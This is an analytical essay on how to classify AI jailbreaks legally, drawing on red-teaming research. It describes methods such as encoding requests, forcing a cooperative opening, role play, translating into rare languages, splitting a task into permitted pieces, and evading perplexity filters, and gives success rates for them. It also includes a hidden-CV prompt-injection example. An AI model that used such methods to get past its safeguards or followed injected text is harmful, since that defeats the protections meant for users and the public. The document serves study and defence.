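# Jailbreak prompts: out-of-distribution inputs, foreseeable misuse or product malfunction?

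## What is a jailbreak, and why does its legal classification matter?

A jailbreak is a prompt, or a series of prompts, written to bypass the safeguards meant to prevent misuse of an AI model. Jailbreaks usually target chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, and the people who write them want something the developer has decided to withhold, like help with a cyberattack or instructions for building a weapon. People have traded jailbreaks online since ChatGPT came out in 2022. Developers have become better at resisting them, but users keep finding new ones.

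When a jailbreak leads to harm, who pays may depend on how a court describes it. An engineer might call the prompt "out of distribution", meaning roughly that it was unlike the training data. The developer's lawyer will probably call the episode misuse, and the injured person's lawyer will call it a malfunction. Governments have also started to act on such descriptions. In June 2026, reports of a jailbreak led the US Commerce Department to bar all foreign nationals from using one of Anthropic's models, and the company then cut off all public access to it, according to the Washington think tank CNAS (2026). That autumn, several US senators from both parties called for civil and criminal liability for the makers and users of misused advanced models, according to Law360's *Senate Panel Seeks To Hold AI Giants Liable For Rogue Hacks*.

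### The model and the safeguards around it

A language model is a program that computes which word, or piece of a word, is likely to come next in a text. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare, Prunkl and colleagues, 2026) describes two broad stages in building one. In the first, pretraining, the developer feeds the model billions or trillions of examples of text and other material, over weeks or months, on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. The resulting "base model" has very broad knowledge, some of it dangerous, and pretraining does not teach it to decline requests.

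That comes in the later stage, post-training, and the part that deals with harmful requests is called safety training. The developer may train the model further on examples of good answers, including refusals, or have people rate the model's outputs and then reward it for producing the kinds they rated highly. Developers also write their own attacks and train the model to resist them, which is called adversarial training.

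The model is one part of the system the public uses. In a mid-2026 post about its Claude Fable 5 model, Anthropic lists safety training as one of several layers, alongside classifiers, access controls and offline monitoring. A classifier is a smaller AI system that checks requests or outputs and blocks those it classifies as harmful. Access controls limit who can use which abilities. In monitoring, the developer looks through usage for signs of abuse and can then close an account.

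Anthropic describes a "safety margin" of requests that the classifier blocks even though they are probably harmless. A wider margin stops more attacks but also turns away more honest users. Anthropic made the margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. Because the company chose that width, a plaintiff could argue in court that it should have been wider.

### What counts as a jailbreak

*Jailbroken* (Wei, Haghtalab and Steinhardt, 2023) gives the most useful definition for research. If a prompt P asks for something a model has been trained to avoid, a jailbreak attack is an attempt to get an on-topic answer to P by submitting a modified prompt, P′. The attack succeeds if the model gives an on-topic answer to P, fails if the model refuses P′, and is unclear otherwise, such as when the reply misunderstands the request. Wei and colleagues did not grade the answers for accuracy, so a "successful"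 jailbreak can produce instructions that do not work.

Anthropic defines a jailbreak more broadly, as any unusual way of prompting a model that bypasses its safeguards, so getting past a classifier counts as well as getting past the model's own refusals. The company also grades jailbreaks by breadth, from narrow ones that unlock something specific to universal ones, in which a single method unlocks a wide range of blocked behaviours.

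Four other things are often called jailbreaks or confused with them. The simplest is a plain harmful request. Someone who asks directly for something dangerous and gets it has not jailbroken the model, because they never modified the original prompt P into a P′. The developer can't reasonably blame the user's ingenuity for the model's answer. To exclude such cases, Wei and colleagues limited their larger test set to 317 requests that neither of two leading models would answer when asked directly.

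Refusals can also weaken over a long conversation without anyone trying to weaken them. In August 2025, facing a lawsuit over a teenager's suicide, OpenAI acknowledged that as an exchange grows, "parts of the model's safety training may degrade" (quoted in the news report *After teen suicide, OpenAI claims it is "helping people when they need it most"*). OpenAI's *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (2026) later announced updates meant to detect signs of risk that emerge gradually. Some jailbreaks also unfold over many messages, so the two cases differ in the user's purpose rather than the conversation's length. A user in distress who keeps typing is not trying to defeat a safeguard, though purpose can be hard to establish from a transcript.

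Prompt injection differs from a jailbreak in who the attacker is. *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, written by David C for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre in December 2025, gives the example of a recruiter who uses a model to score job applications. One applicant hides text in a CV telling the model to approve it. The model processes the recruiter's instructions and the CV as a single run of text, with no built-in boundary between them, and may follow the applicant's instruction. The recruiter, who is the user, is the victim. In a jailbreak the user is the attacker, so blaming "the user" means something different in each case. Usage varies, though, and the UK government's guidance *AI Insights* (2026) applies "prompt injection" to manipulative prompts in general and treats the hidden-text kind as a subtype, "indirect" injection.

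Finally, some developers publish their models' weights, the numbers learned in training, for anyone to download. A person with the weights does not need a clever prompt, because they can retrain the model on harmful examples or delete the code that filters its outputs. Bengio and colleagues point out that the developer cannot recall the copies or make anyone install a fix. Changing a model this way is like sawing the guard off a machine after buying it, whereas a jailbreak leaves the product exactly as the developer supplied it.

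### Inside and outside a distribution

A distribution of inputs assigns a probability to every possible input. For a spam filter trained on English email, an English advertisement for watches is in distribution, because messages like it are common in the training data, while a message in Finnish is out of distribution. Formally, an input x is out of distribution when its probability p(x) falls below some small threshold. Any one long message has a tiny probability, so in practice the comparison is between kinds of message rather than exact strings.

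The glossary of the *International AI Safety Report 2026* defines an out-of-distribution failure more loosely, as one involving inputs, environments or tasks "not encountered during training". Read literally, this definition would cover most chatbot prompts, since few repeat a training example word for word.

Whether a prompt is "out of distribution" depends on which distribution is meant. At least three matter for a chatbot: the pretraining data, the safety-training data, and the prompts people send after release. The same prompt can be ordinary in one and very rare in another. Wei and colleagues explain many jailbreaks by such a gap between pretraining and safety training, which they call mismatched generalization.

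An input can be improbable in a dataset and still be foreseeable, because foreseeability depends on what a person should have expected. For example, a company that trains its spam filter on English and then sells it in Helsinki can foresee that the filter will receive Finnish email.

### Negligence, defects and legal cause

Tort law covers civil wrongs for which an injured person can sue for compensation. The basic claim is negligence, a failure to take reasonable care. *Products Liability for Artificial Intelligence* (Sharkey, 2024) traces the modern use of negligence against manufacturers to *MacPherson v. Buick*, an early twentieth-century case that let people sue a carmaker they had no contract with. In a negligence suit over a jailbreak, the evidence would be about the developer's conduct: how it tested the model, what it knew, and how it responded to reports.

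Under strict product liability, the seller of a defective product is liable for the harm the defect causes, even if the seller took all reasonable care. The American Law Institute's *Restatement of the Law Third, Torts*, an influential summary of the law that does not bind courts, divides defects into three kinds. A product has a manufacturing defect when it departs from its intended design, like a bottle that explodes because of a hairline crack in the glass. It has a design defect when the design itself is unreasonably dangerous. The third kind of defect is inadequate instructions or warnings. Sharkey reports that most American courts now assess design defects by weighing a product's risks against its usefulness. The Restatement also requires the plaintiff to point to a reasonable alternative design, a demanding test that courts have not widely adopted.

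Injury alone does not prove a defect. The legal textbook platform Open Casebook gives the example of a driver who crashed into a bike shop in a car that, as far as anyone knew, was working properly. Strict liability also applies only to products, a word courts have traditionally reserved for tangible goods. Sharkey wants courts to look instead at whether a technology exposes society to grave and widespread harm, a test that would cover AI. But in suits over a 2025 mass shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI told a federal court that ChatGPT cannot be considered a product, much less a defective one, according to Law360's *OpenAI Asserts ChatGPT Not Liable For 'Third Party' Crime*. If the court accepts that, the plaintiffs cannot use strict liability and have to rely on other claims, such as negligence.

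Whatever the claim, the plaintiff must also show legal cause. It is not enough that the harm would not have happened without the defendant's act, because almost every harm has a long list of causes in that sense. The connection has to be close enough to justify liability, and courts often judge closeness by whether the harm was foreseeable. A later act by somebody else, especially a crime, may be a superseding cause, which relieves the earlier wrongdoer of liability. OpenAI has also argued in the Florida litigation that it could not have known what the gunman planned, as Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes* reports. (Those suits are not about a jailbreak, but a defendant in a jailbreak case would very likely say the same thing.)

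However, other people's later acts do not always end a manufacturer's responsibility. Sharkey points to *Air & Liquid Systems Corp. v. DeVries*, in which the US Supreme Court held that a turbine maker could be liable for failing to warn about asbestos in parts that another company added later. On Sharkey's reading, a maker is liable for this only if it had reason to know that the later act would happen. Sharkey puts most weight on the Court's reasoning that the maker of the main product is often better placed to warn of the danger than the maker of the added part.

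### One event, three labels

Suppose a company sells access to a chatbot that it has trained to refuse to help people break into others' accounts. A man asks for such help and the chatbot refuses. He rewrites the request in a contorted form that nobody at the company has seen before, and this time the chatbot answers. He uses the answer to empty his neighbour's savings account, and the neighbour sues the company.

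The safety-training data contained nothing like the man's prompt, so the prompt was out of distribution. He meant to steal and he broke the terms of service, so this was misuse. The company built the safeguard to stop this sort of request and it didn't, so this was a malfunction. All three statements are true, and they are compatible because they describe different things: the prompt's relation to a dataset, the man's purpose, and whether the system did what its maker built it to do.

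The labels can mislead because each suggests a conclusion about blame that doesn't follow from the label alone. "Out of distribution" suggests that nobody could have known, and so perhaps nobody is to blame. "Misuse" suggests that the man is to blame, and "malfunction" that the company is. If a researcher had emailed the company a very similar prompt a month before the theft, and the company had done nothing, all three labels would fit just as well, but the company's legal position would be much worse.

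Even a careful definition of a malfunction can leave open whether a jailbreak is one. Bengio and colleagues define a malfunction as a system's failure to operate "as intended by its developer or user", but the chatbot did what its user intended and failed only to do what its developer intended.

### The responsibility gap

A company that prefers to call jailbreak prompts "out of distribution" can find support in philosophy. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, starts from the premise that people are responsible only for what they control, and that control requires knowing the relevant facts and being free to choose between alternatives. The maker of an ordinary machine specifies how it will behave, usually in an operating manual, and an operator who runs it as specified takes over both control and responsibility. If the machine departs from the specification, responsibility returns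 to the maker. For example, someone who burns down a house while using a candle properly is responsible for the fire, but the manufacturer is responsible if the candle explodes.

Machines that learn do not fit this division. Matthias imagines a lift that keeps adjusting itself to the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting for half an hour, and the missed meeting costs a lot of money. The operator gave no wrong command. The manufacturer can reply that the lift had altered its own parameters since installation, so nobody could have predicted or prevented this failure. Matthias concludes that nobody had enough control to be justly held responsible. Society can either stop using such machines, which Matthias considers unrealistic, or face a responsibility gap.

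The company in the invented case could adapt the argument as follows. The chatbot's behaviour emerged from training, and nobody wrote it line by line. Nobody can read the model's knowledge directly from its weights, so the only way to find out what it will do is to test it, and no one can test every possible prompt. This prompt was unlike anything in the tests. The company therefore lacked control over the answer, and making the company pay would be unjust.

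The adaptation is weaker than the original. Matthias's central cases are machines that keep learning while in use, but a chatbot's weights ordinarily stay fixed between updates. The man's prompt did not change them, so the model that answered him was the one the company had been selling. The point about unreadable weights still applies, and it is probably the best part of the defence. But a gap in Matthias's sense also requires that nobody is to blame, and here the thief is to blame. The remaining dispute is whether the company shares the blame with the thief, or has to pay because he has no money or nobody can find him.

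Matthias's candle example does not settle that, because he assigns responsibility for both a sound candle and a faulty one on the assumption that the owner uses it properly. The man used the chatbot improperly, and it also failed to do what its maker built it to do.

Two of Matthias's footnotes limit the argument further. In one, he allows that a lift manufacturer might still be responsible for selling lifts of this type without properly advertising their dangers. In the other, he concedes that makers can predict errors statistically, but denies that this helps, because a statistic does not guarantee that any particular error won't occur. That may be right about moral blame, but tort law does not require a maker to foresee the particular error. Under strict liability, a bottler pays for the injury an exploding bottle causes, even though it did not know which bottle would explode.

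## Why does safety training cover less ground than a model's capabilities?

Wei and colleagues trace many jailbreaks to a gap between pretraining and safety training. Pretraining text includes many languages, file formats, ciphers, slang and the house styles of well-known websites, and a large model learns to follow instructions in a good share of them. Safety training uses far fewer and much less varied examples. As a result, the model can follow instructions in some forms of writing in which it was never shown a refusal, and it may carry out a harmful request that arrives in one of them.

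This is called mismatched generalization because a model's ability to follow instructions and its refusal of harmful requests both extend to inputs unlike the training examples, but its ability to follow instructions extends further. The paper's main example is a standard encoding that computers use to send files as plain text. Large models probably learn it during pretraining, but Wei and colleagues think the developers' safety data probably contained nothing so unnatural.

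The account is easier to check when written in sets. Let H be the inputs that ask for something harmful, and let C be the inputs a model can act on, in the sense of giving an on-topic answer. Let R be the part of H on which the model reliably refuses. The exposed inputs are then

G = (H ∩ C) − R

or, in words, the harmful requests that the model can act on and does not reliably refuse. A harmful request outside C is no threat, because the model answers it with nonsense or says that it can't understand. Pretraining does most to determine C, and safety training does most to determine R.

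"Reliably" has to be defined with a number, because a model's replies to the same prompt vary from one attempt to the next. Suppose a model refuses a prompt 99% of the time and the attempts are independent. Someone who submits it 100 times then has a 63% chance of getting at least one answer (1 − 0.99^100). Whether the prompt belongs in R or G therefore depends on how many times the user is willing to try it, with more attempts moving it from R to G.

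### Competing objectives

Some jailbreaks are in plain English, which safety training covers. For these, Wei and colleagues propose a different cause, competing objectives. Developers train the same model to continue text plausibly, follow instructions and refuse harmful requests, and a prompt can make the first two conflict with the third. Some prompts tell the model to begin its reply in a cooperative tone. That instruction is harmless in itself, and training penalises a model for refusing harmless instructions. After such an opening, a refusal would be an unlikely continuation, since people who have just agreed to help seldom decline in the next sentence. Other prompts forbid the phrases that models usually use to refuse.

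Wei and colleagues confirmed that the wording of these instructions mattered. GPT-4 gave harmful answers to 22% of test requests when told to begin with a cooperative phrase, and to 6% when told to begin with a neutral greeting. Forbidding the usual phrases of refusal led to harmful answers on 25% of requests, while reversing the rules so that they invited an apology led to none.

Mismatched generalization explains failures on encoded text, rare languages and strange formats, while competing objectives explain failures on role play and demands about tone or wording. Prompts of the second kind can consist entirely of common English sentences, so a developer who calls every jailbreak out of distribution is relying only on the first explanation.

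The two causes also call for different remedies. More varied safety data should help with mismatched generalization. Competing objectives comes from what the training optimises. Wei and colleagues point to the method behind InstructGPT, an OpenAI model on which GPT-4 built. Roughly, it maximises

reward − β × (distance from the base model) + γ × (fit to pretraining text)

where β and γ are positive weights. The reward term includes people's preference for safe answers. The other two terms hold the model close to what it was before anyone taught it to refuse, so even during safety training the model is trading safety against plausible text.

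### The tests of 2023

Wei and colleagues tested GPT-4, the smaller GPT-3.5 Turbo and Anthropic's Claude v1.3 on 32 harmful requests. Half came from OpenAI's report on GPT-4 and half were adapted from Anthropic's test data, so the developers had already seen requests like these and used them to improve the models. The researchers tried every request with 30 methods, including a control that submitted it unchanged, and labelled the replies by hand. The table shows the share of requests that got an on-topic harmful answer with some of these methods.

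| Method | GPT-4 | Claude v1.3 |
|---|---|---|
| Request unchanged | 3% | 0% |
| Cooperative opening prescribed | 22% | 0% |
| Usual phrases of refusal forbidden | 25% | 16% |
| Request and answer both encoded | 34% | 38% |
| A popular role-play prompt | 75% | 0% |
| Best combination of simple methods | 94% | 84% |
| At least one of 28 methods | 100% | 100% |

They then tried the three strongest methods on the 317 requests they had set aside. At least one method worked on 96% of the requests with GPT-4 and 99% with Claude.

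The results support a weak version of the theory better than a strong one. GPT-4 still refused 66% of the encoded requests, so refusal had carried over to the encoding considerably, though much less than the ability to read it. There is evidence that Anthropic had trained Claude specifically against harmful role play, and Claude refused even a harmless request when a role-play prompt surrounded it. But other methods still got through on every request. Training against one class of attack had added that class to R, but apparently little else.

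The main weakness of this explanation is that Wei and colleagues could confirm it only indirectly, because OpenAI and Anthropic do not publish their training data. If the only evidence that a format was missing from the safety data is that a jailbreak in that format worked, the reasoning is circular and no successful jailbreak could disprove the explanation.

### Why a bigger model does not close the gap

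Wei and colleagues argue that making models larger does not solve the problem by itself and can make it worse. They compared how the two OpenAI models responded to encoded requests. GPT-3.5 Turbo mostly could not understand them, and 91% of its replies were too confused to classify. GPT-4 could read them, and answered a third. The smaller model had been protected by its inability to read the requests. In terms of the sets, C had grown more than R.

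Ten simple ways of altering a request, used alone or together, make 1,023 possible combinations, and a developer can't write example refusals for all of them, let alone for each one on every harmful topic.

Wei and colleagues conclude that safeguards must be as sophisticated as the model they protect, a requirement the researchers call safety-capability parity. For example, a filter that can't decode an encoding can't flag a harmful request written in it. This is persuasive for a filter that has to recognise harm. But parity may be less necessary than Wei and colleagues suggest, because a developer can also block text that the filter can't decode, although this would turn away some honest users.

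### A language with known contents

Jain, Lubana and colleagues (2024), in *What Makes and Breaks Safety Fine-tuning?*, avoided the problem of secret data by inventing a language and training tiny models on it from scratch, so they knew exactly what each stage of training contained. An input in this language names two operations and a string of symbols to perform them on. Whether it counts as unsafe depends on the combination of operations and string, much as "design" is harmful with "bomb" but not with "bicycle". In the safety stage, they trained the models to output a blank symbol for unsafe combinations and to carry out the operations on safe ones.

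The language has twelve operation symbols. The researchers left two of them out of safety training, though each had an exact synonym among the other ten. A model that had learned a general rule for refusing certain operations on certain strings would have refused the two omitted symbols as well, but the models hardly ever did. After direct preference optimization, a common method that trains on pairs of better and worse answers, the model output blanks for ordinary unsafe inputs with 99.6% accuracy. When an unsafe input used one of the omitted symbols, the model carried out the instruction with 96.1% accuracy. Across three training methods, each at two learning rates, accuracy in carrying out these unsafe instructions ranged from 92.3% to 100%.

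Jain and colleagues also studied how this happens inside the network. Safety training makes a small change to a layer's weights. This change strongly affects the activations that unsafe inputs produce but has almost no effect on those of safe inputs, so the two form separate clusters. Successful jailbreaks produced activations close to the safe cluster. The weight change barely affected them, and the model processed the jailbreaks as it would safe requests. As a check, the researchers multiplied the weight change by a factor greater than one. This made the model trained with the weakest of the three methods more resistant to jailbreaks without reducing its performance on safe inputs.

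They also built prompts with competing objectives by mixing safe and unsafe elements in one input, and the successful ones again resembled safe inputs internally. The two causes may therefore be different ways of writing a prompt that lead to much the same failure inside the model.

A three-million-parameter model trained on an artificial language is very different from GPT-4, and a synonym that never appears in safety training is an unusually harsh test. Real languages share names, loanwords and sentence patterns, which can help refusals carry over from one language to another. The researchers did find the same separate clusters in two of Meta's Llama models, although that comparison is less exact because Meta had not released a version of the model with instruction training alone.

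### The first words of a reply

Safety training can also fall short within a single answer. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep*, Qi, Panda and colleagues (2024) found that it mainly affects the first few tokens (words or pieces of words) of a reply. Llama-2-7B-Chat, one of Meta's safety-trained models, began 96.1% of its replies to 330 harmful requests with "I cannot" or "I apologize". When the researchers forced even the base version of the model, which had no safety training, to start its replies with a short apology and refusal, the share of harmful answers fell from 68.6% to 2.1%.

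Conversely, when the researchers supplied the first five tokens of a harmful answer, the safety-trained model went on to produce harmful content in 42.1% of cases. With forty tokens, it did so in 57.0%.

A little probability shows why training might stop at the surface. Let h be a harmful answer to a request x, and h₁ its first token. Then

P(h | x) = P(h₁ | x) × P(rest of h | x, h₁)

Training can make a harmful reply very unlikely by lowering the chance that the model starts to comply, without lowering the chance that it continues once it has started. The usual training data does not discourage this. Example refusals written by people do not begin with bomb-making instructions and then switch to a refusal. When developers reward or penalise the model's own replies, those replies nearly always begin with a refusal already, so developers rarely have a harmful continuation to penalise.

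This explains why dictating a cooperative opening works, and it connects the two theories. Half-finished harmful answers are a kind of text that safety training leaves out, so such openings work partly because of mismatched generalization. It also fits an odd result from the 2023 tests with GPT-4. Encoding only the request worked on 9% of requests, while encoding the answer as well, which meant it did not begin with the usual words, worked on 34%.

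Qi and colleagues tried to fix this by writing the missing data, 256 training examples in which a harmful answer starts and then breaks off into a refusal. They mixed these with ordinary harmless requests. After training, the model continued a five-token harmful opening in 2.8% of cases, down from 42.1%. On the same set of requests, the success rate of attacks that use a computer search to find a disruptive string of characters fell less, from 36.5% to 18.4%. The model's general usefulness declined slightly, with its win rate against a reference model falling from 51.8% to 49.5%.

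A later paper, *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026), describes a method that trains in stages. Between the 20th and 100th tokens of a reply, it suppresses unsafe words about 2.7 times as strongly as standard training does. *Any-Depth Alignment* (2025) reports that a model's internal signal of harm grows clearer as a harmful reply gets longer. The signal is concentrated at the special markers that open the model's turn and is weak in the reply's ordinary words, but a developer can read it by inserting such a marker partway through the reply.

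### Training on rules, and filters around the model

Many developers no longer rely on examples of refusals alone. OpenAI's *Deliberative alignment* (December 2024) described a method that teaches a model the text of the company's safety rules and trains it to reason about them before it answers. The hope is that the model will apply a rule to a request that is encoded or in Swahili, even if no training example covered such a request. According to the abstract of the research paper of the same name (2024), the method made models harder to jailbreak, cut needless refusals and improved generalization to inputs outside the training distribution.

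*Safety Reasoning with Guidelines* (2025) argues that direct refusal training leads models to rely on superficial shortcuts. It sets out a way of training models to reason about the safety of each request, which did much better against unfamiliar attacks. This agrees with the work of Qi and colleagues, since the stock openings they describe are a very clear example of such a shortcut.

Developers have also put classifiers around the model. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 in June 2026, it routed queries on some sensitive topics to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8. The company said this happened in under 5% of sessions on average.

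A classifier has its own training data, so it can have the same gap. *Safety Through Reasoning* (2025), a study of filters that reason before classifying, used only English safety data and limits its conclusions to English. As Wei and colleagues warned, a filter trained this way could miss a request in Khmer that the model behind it can process easily.

### How far refusals now extend to other languages

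Comparing languages allows a fairly clean measurement, because translation changes a request's form but keeps its content. In *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026) tested three small open models on 572 harmful requests in each of 23 languages. They grouped the languages by their share of Common Crawl, a large public archive of web pages. In languages with more than 1% of the archive, such as English and Japanese, the models refused 87.9% of harmful requests on average. They refused 78.9% in languages with between 0.1% and 1%, and 43.9% in six languages below 0.1%, including Swahili, Burmese and Yoruba. The models differed widely in this last group, where Google's Gemma refused 70.3% and Alibaba's Qwen refused 28.8%.

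Aziz and colleagues tested whether the models understand the rare languages too poorly to tell what is harmful. They averaged the models' internal activations for harmful prompts in the well-covered languages, subtracted the average for harmless ones, and scaled the difference to get a direction v. The harmfulness score of a prompt x is s(x) = h(x) · v, where h(x) is its activation. The score separated harmful prompts from harmless ones well, even in the rare languages. In most languages, a randomly chosen harmful prompt had more than an 85% chance of outscoring a randomly chosen harmless one. But harmful prompts scored lower in all the rare languages, so fewer of them reached the level at which the model refuses.

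This is a milder failure than the one in Jain and colleagues' artificial language, where the model treated the missing symbols almost exactly like safe ones. It is also easier to repair. Aziz and colleagues used 32 harmful and 32 harmless examples from each language to reset the threshold, then adjusted the activations to match, without retraining the model. In the rare languages, the gap between the refusal rates for harmful and harmless requests rose from about 34 percentage points to 54.5, though the model still answered many harmful requests.

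*Multilingual Refusal Alignment for Safer Large Language Models* (2026) compared seven open models and found average attack success rates in less common languages ranging from 1.16% to 37.22%. This spread suggests that poor coverage of rare languages results from how each developer trained its model, rather than being inevitable. *AfriGuard* (2026) covered ten African languages and found lower refusal rates for unsafe prompts in most of them than for English translations of the same prompts. The size of the gap depended on the software used to judge the replies. The project's own evaluator counted more refusals than the baseline evaluator did, perhaps partly because it could process longer texts without truncating them.

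*Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports a much smaller gap in a joint test by government institutes from several countries. On two open models and ten languages, the share of acceptable replies in every language was within roughly 10 to 15% of the English result. Protection against jailbreaks was the weakest of the five areas tested. The results come from a single run per language, and the prompts included harmless ones, which probably narrows the differences. Only one of the ten languages, Swahili, is among the six rare languages in which Aziz and colleagues found the steepest drop.

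Vij and colleagues also noticed more invented or garbled text in Farsi, Telugu and Swahili. A garbled reply is less useful to a criminal, so both C and R are smaller in these languages. That limits the danger for now. But a developer who improves a model's Telugu without extending its refusals would repeat the step from GPT-3.5 Turbo to GPT-4.

For the leading commercial models, the public figures cover only widely used languages. Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 pools results from Arabic, English, French, Hindi, Korean, Mandarin Chinese and Russian, none of which is in Aziz and colleagues' rarest group. Without a system prompt (a developer's standing instructions, placed before the conversation), 94.67% of the model's replies to harmful requests were harmless, slightly below the 96.94% for its predecessor, Fable 5. With the system prompt from Anthropic's own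 chat product, Fable 5.1's figure rose to 99.53%. A pooled figure could hide a weak result in one language, but a third-party summary of an earlier model's card, *Section 8*, reports only minimal differences among the same seven.

Translation also makes a jailbreak harder to define. *SomaliBench Eval* (2026) measures how refusals change between English and Somali without trying to optimise any attack. An English speaker who translates a refused request into Somali to get an answer has jailbroken the model, but a Somali speaker who types the same sentence is only asking a question.

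### Familiar language, unfamiliar purpose

Anthropic's reviewers found that one of its newest models, Mythos 5.1 (the version of Fable 5.1 with fewer safeguards), was somewhat more susceptible than the previous model to framings that make a harmful request look legitimate. For example, it was slightly more likely to voice an extremist character when the user presented the task as an academic or historical exercise. In long conversations, it sometimes relaxed a limit it had set earlier. These weaknesses are closer to competing objectives than to mismatched generalization, because the prompts use fluent, ordinary language rather than strange formats, and the model's helpfulness conflicts with its caution.

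Neither of the 2023 explanations covers well the case where an attacker splits a harmful task into requests that the developer wants the model to answer. Trajectory Labs, a testing company hired by Anthropic, spent about 74 hours trying to get Fable 5.1 to reproduce known cyberattacks. The model's safeguards blocked requests that stated the goal. In ten sessions, the testers instead split the task into pieces that Anthropic's policy allows, such as a software fix and a test to confirm that it works. Four of these sessions produced a working attack, each time with a second, weaker model supplying the critical final steps.

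## Are jailbreak prompts out of distribution?

The programming tasks that got past Fable 5.1's safeguards in Trajectory Labs' tests were similar to requests that developers make every day. By contrast, hardly anyone would send a harmful question in a computer encoding by accident. Both can defeat a safeguard, so "out of distribution" probably doesn't describe all jailbreaks equally well.

The answer also depends on which distribution is meant, and researchers mean different ones. Wei and colleagues meant the safety-training data. *Hiding in Plain Text* (2026), which describes a jailbreak detector, counts an attack as out of distribution if its harmful goal was missing from the data used to calibrate the detector. Qian, Cui and colleagues ask in *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* (2026) whether a series of attacks comes from outside a list of methods the defender already knows.

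### Four distributions

Four distributions matter most for a chatbot, and pretraining data is the broadest. Jailbreaks in readable language seldom lie far outside it, because the model has to understand a request to answer it. The inputs most clearly outside it are the nonsense strings that attackers find by computer search and attach to readable requests.

Safety-training data is far narrower, and the prompts people send after release keep changing. The fourth distribution is the set of prompts the developer tests with. The developer's knowledge of its product depends on these prompts, and the developer can make them as varied as it likes. For example, according to *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (Kramár, Engels and colleagues, 2026), Google DeepMind trained detectors of cyber misuse for its Gemini models on short prompts and conversations of several turns. It then also tested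 them on very long prompts, known jailbreaks and machine-generated attacks.

An example with invented numbers shows how much the four can differ. Suppose many of a chatbot's users type Hindi in English letters, and a kind of prompt counts as out of distribution when it makes up less than 0.01% of a collection.

| Collection | Share that is Hindi in English letters (invented) | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
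| Pretraining documents | 1 in 5,000 | In distribution |
| Safety-training examples | 0 in 100,000 | Out of distribution |
| Prompts from users | 1 in 50 | In distribution |
| Developer's test prompts | 10 in 20,000 | In distribution |

If a harmful request of this kind gets through, the developer can say that nothing like it was in the safety-training data, and the injured person can say that the chatbot receives such messages constantly. Both would be telling the truth. A chatbot that receives ten million messages a day would get 200,000 of this kind.

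The last row provides limited reassurance because ten test prompts can miss a fault. If all ten are harmful requests and the model wrongly answers one in ten requests of this kind, there is a 35% chance (0.9^10) that it refuses all ten and the developer notices nothing. The cut-off is also arbitrary. If it were 1 in 1,000, the pretraining documents and the test prompts would both change to "out of distribution", even though the model and its users would be the same.

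### Perplexity

To go beyond counting kinds of prompt, researchers need a measure of how unusual a particular prompt is. The simplest is perplexity, which measures how badly a language model predicts a text. For a text x of t tokens,

PPL(x) = exp[ −(1/t) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) ]

where p(xᵢ | x₁ … xᵢ₋₁) is the probability that the model assigns to each token, given the ones before it. If a model gives three tokens in a row probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the perplexity is 4. That is the same as if the model had faced four equally likely options each time.

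Perplexity depends much more on a text's form than on its meaning. *Revisiting Character-level Adversarial Attacks for Language Models* (2024) gives the perplexity of three short sentences under GPT-2, an early OpenAI model. "This film is good" scores 137. Changing "good" to "bad" reverses the opinion and raises the score to 237, while misspelling "good" as "goodd" raises it to 1,045.

*Detecting Language Model Attacks with Perplexity* (Alon and Kamfonas, 2023) tested whether perplexity could reveal attacks made with nonsense strings. Alon and Kamfonas generated about 1,400 such attacks and scored them with GPT-2. Nearly 90% had a perplexity above 1,000. However, some ordinary prompts scored ten times higher than the attacks, particularly very short ones and those with code, mathematics, misspellings or languages other than English. Alon and Kamfonas therefore trained a classifier on both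 perplexity and length, because the attacks were long and the ordinary prompts with the highest perplexity were short. In the final test, the classifier caught 355 of 359 machine-made attacks but none of the 23 jailbreaks written by hand.

Jain, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2023), in *Baseline Defenses for Adversarial Attacks Against Aligned Language Models*, tested a filter that flags prompts with perplexity above a threshold. They set the threshold at the highest perplexity found in a collection of plainly worded harmful requests, so the filter let all of those requests through by design. It was meant to catch unusual text, and the model still had to recognise harm. The filter stopped virtually all the machine-made attacks on five open models, but it also flagged 6% of ordinary instructions, or 9% when it scored stretches of ten tokens separately. Jain and colleagues thought this would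 be too many for a real product unless flagged prompts went on to further checks rather than being discarded.

They also tried attacks that searched for a string that had low perplexity and produced a harmful answer. The search methods of the time could rarely achieve both, which suggested that the filter might withstand such attacks. A year later, in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024) built a filter from the frequencies of pairs of adjacent tokens in a trillion tokens of public text, and set it to let 99.9% of real text through. It blocked the strongest machine-made attack in its original form. But after the researchers adapted the attack to use more common pairs, it succeeded 82% of the time on average across ten open models, compared with 89% without the filter.

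Fluent jailbreaks don't need this adaptation. A false cover story in plain English has about the same perplexity as a true one, because the words are equally predictable. Similarly, Google's *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that a perplexity filter worked extremely well on unreadable prompt injections and poorly on readable ones.

### Detectors that read activations

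A jailbreak that reads like an ordinary prompt might still produce unusual activations, the values each layer of a language model computes as it processes text. *Jailbreaking Leaves a Trace* (2026) found that the activations from jailbreaks and harmless prompts are broadly similar, with small but consistent differences at particular layers. Bypassing those layers disrupted 78 of 100 jailbreaks and left the replies to 94 of 100 harmless prompts intact.

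*Defending Jailbreak Attacks on Large Language Models via Manifold Trajectory Kinetics* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) tracks a prompt through all of a model's layers. Its detector, MTK, uses a reference bank of 800 harmless prompts and 800 openly harmful ones, with no jailbreaks. At each layer, MTK ranks all 1,600 by how close their activations are to those of the new prompt, then records the average rank of the ten nearest harmless prompts. If the new prompt is harmless, its nearest neighbours should be harmless too, so this average should stay low across all layers. A jailbreak tends to resemble the harmful prompts in the middle layers and drift towards the harmless ones later, as the model moves towards answering. A standard anomaly detector, trained only on the sequences of average ranks ("trajectories") from harmless prompts, flags unusual ones.

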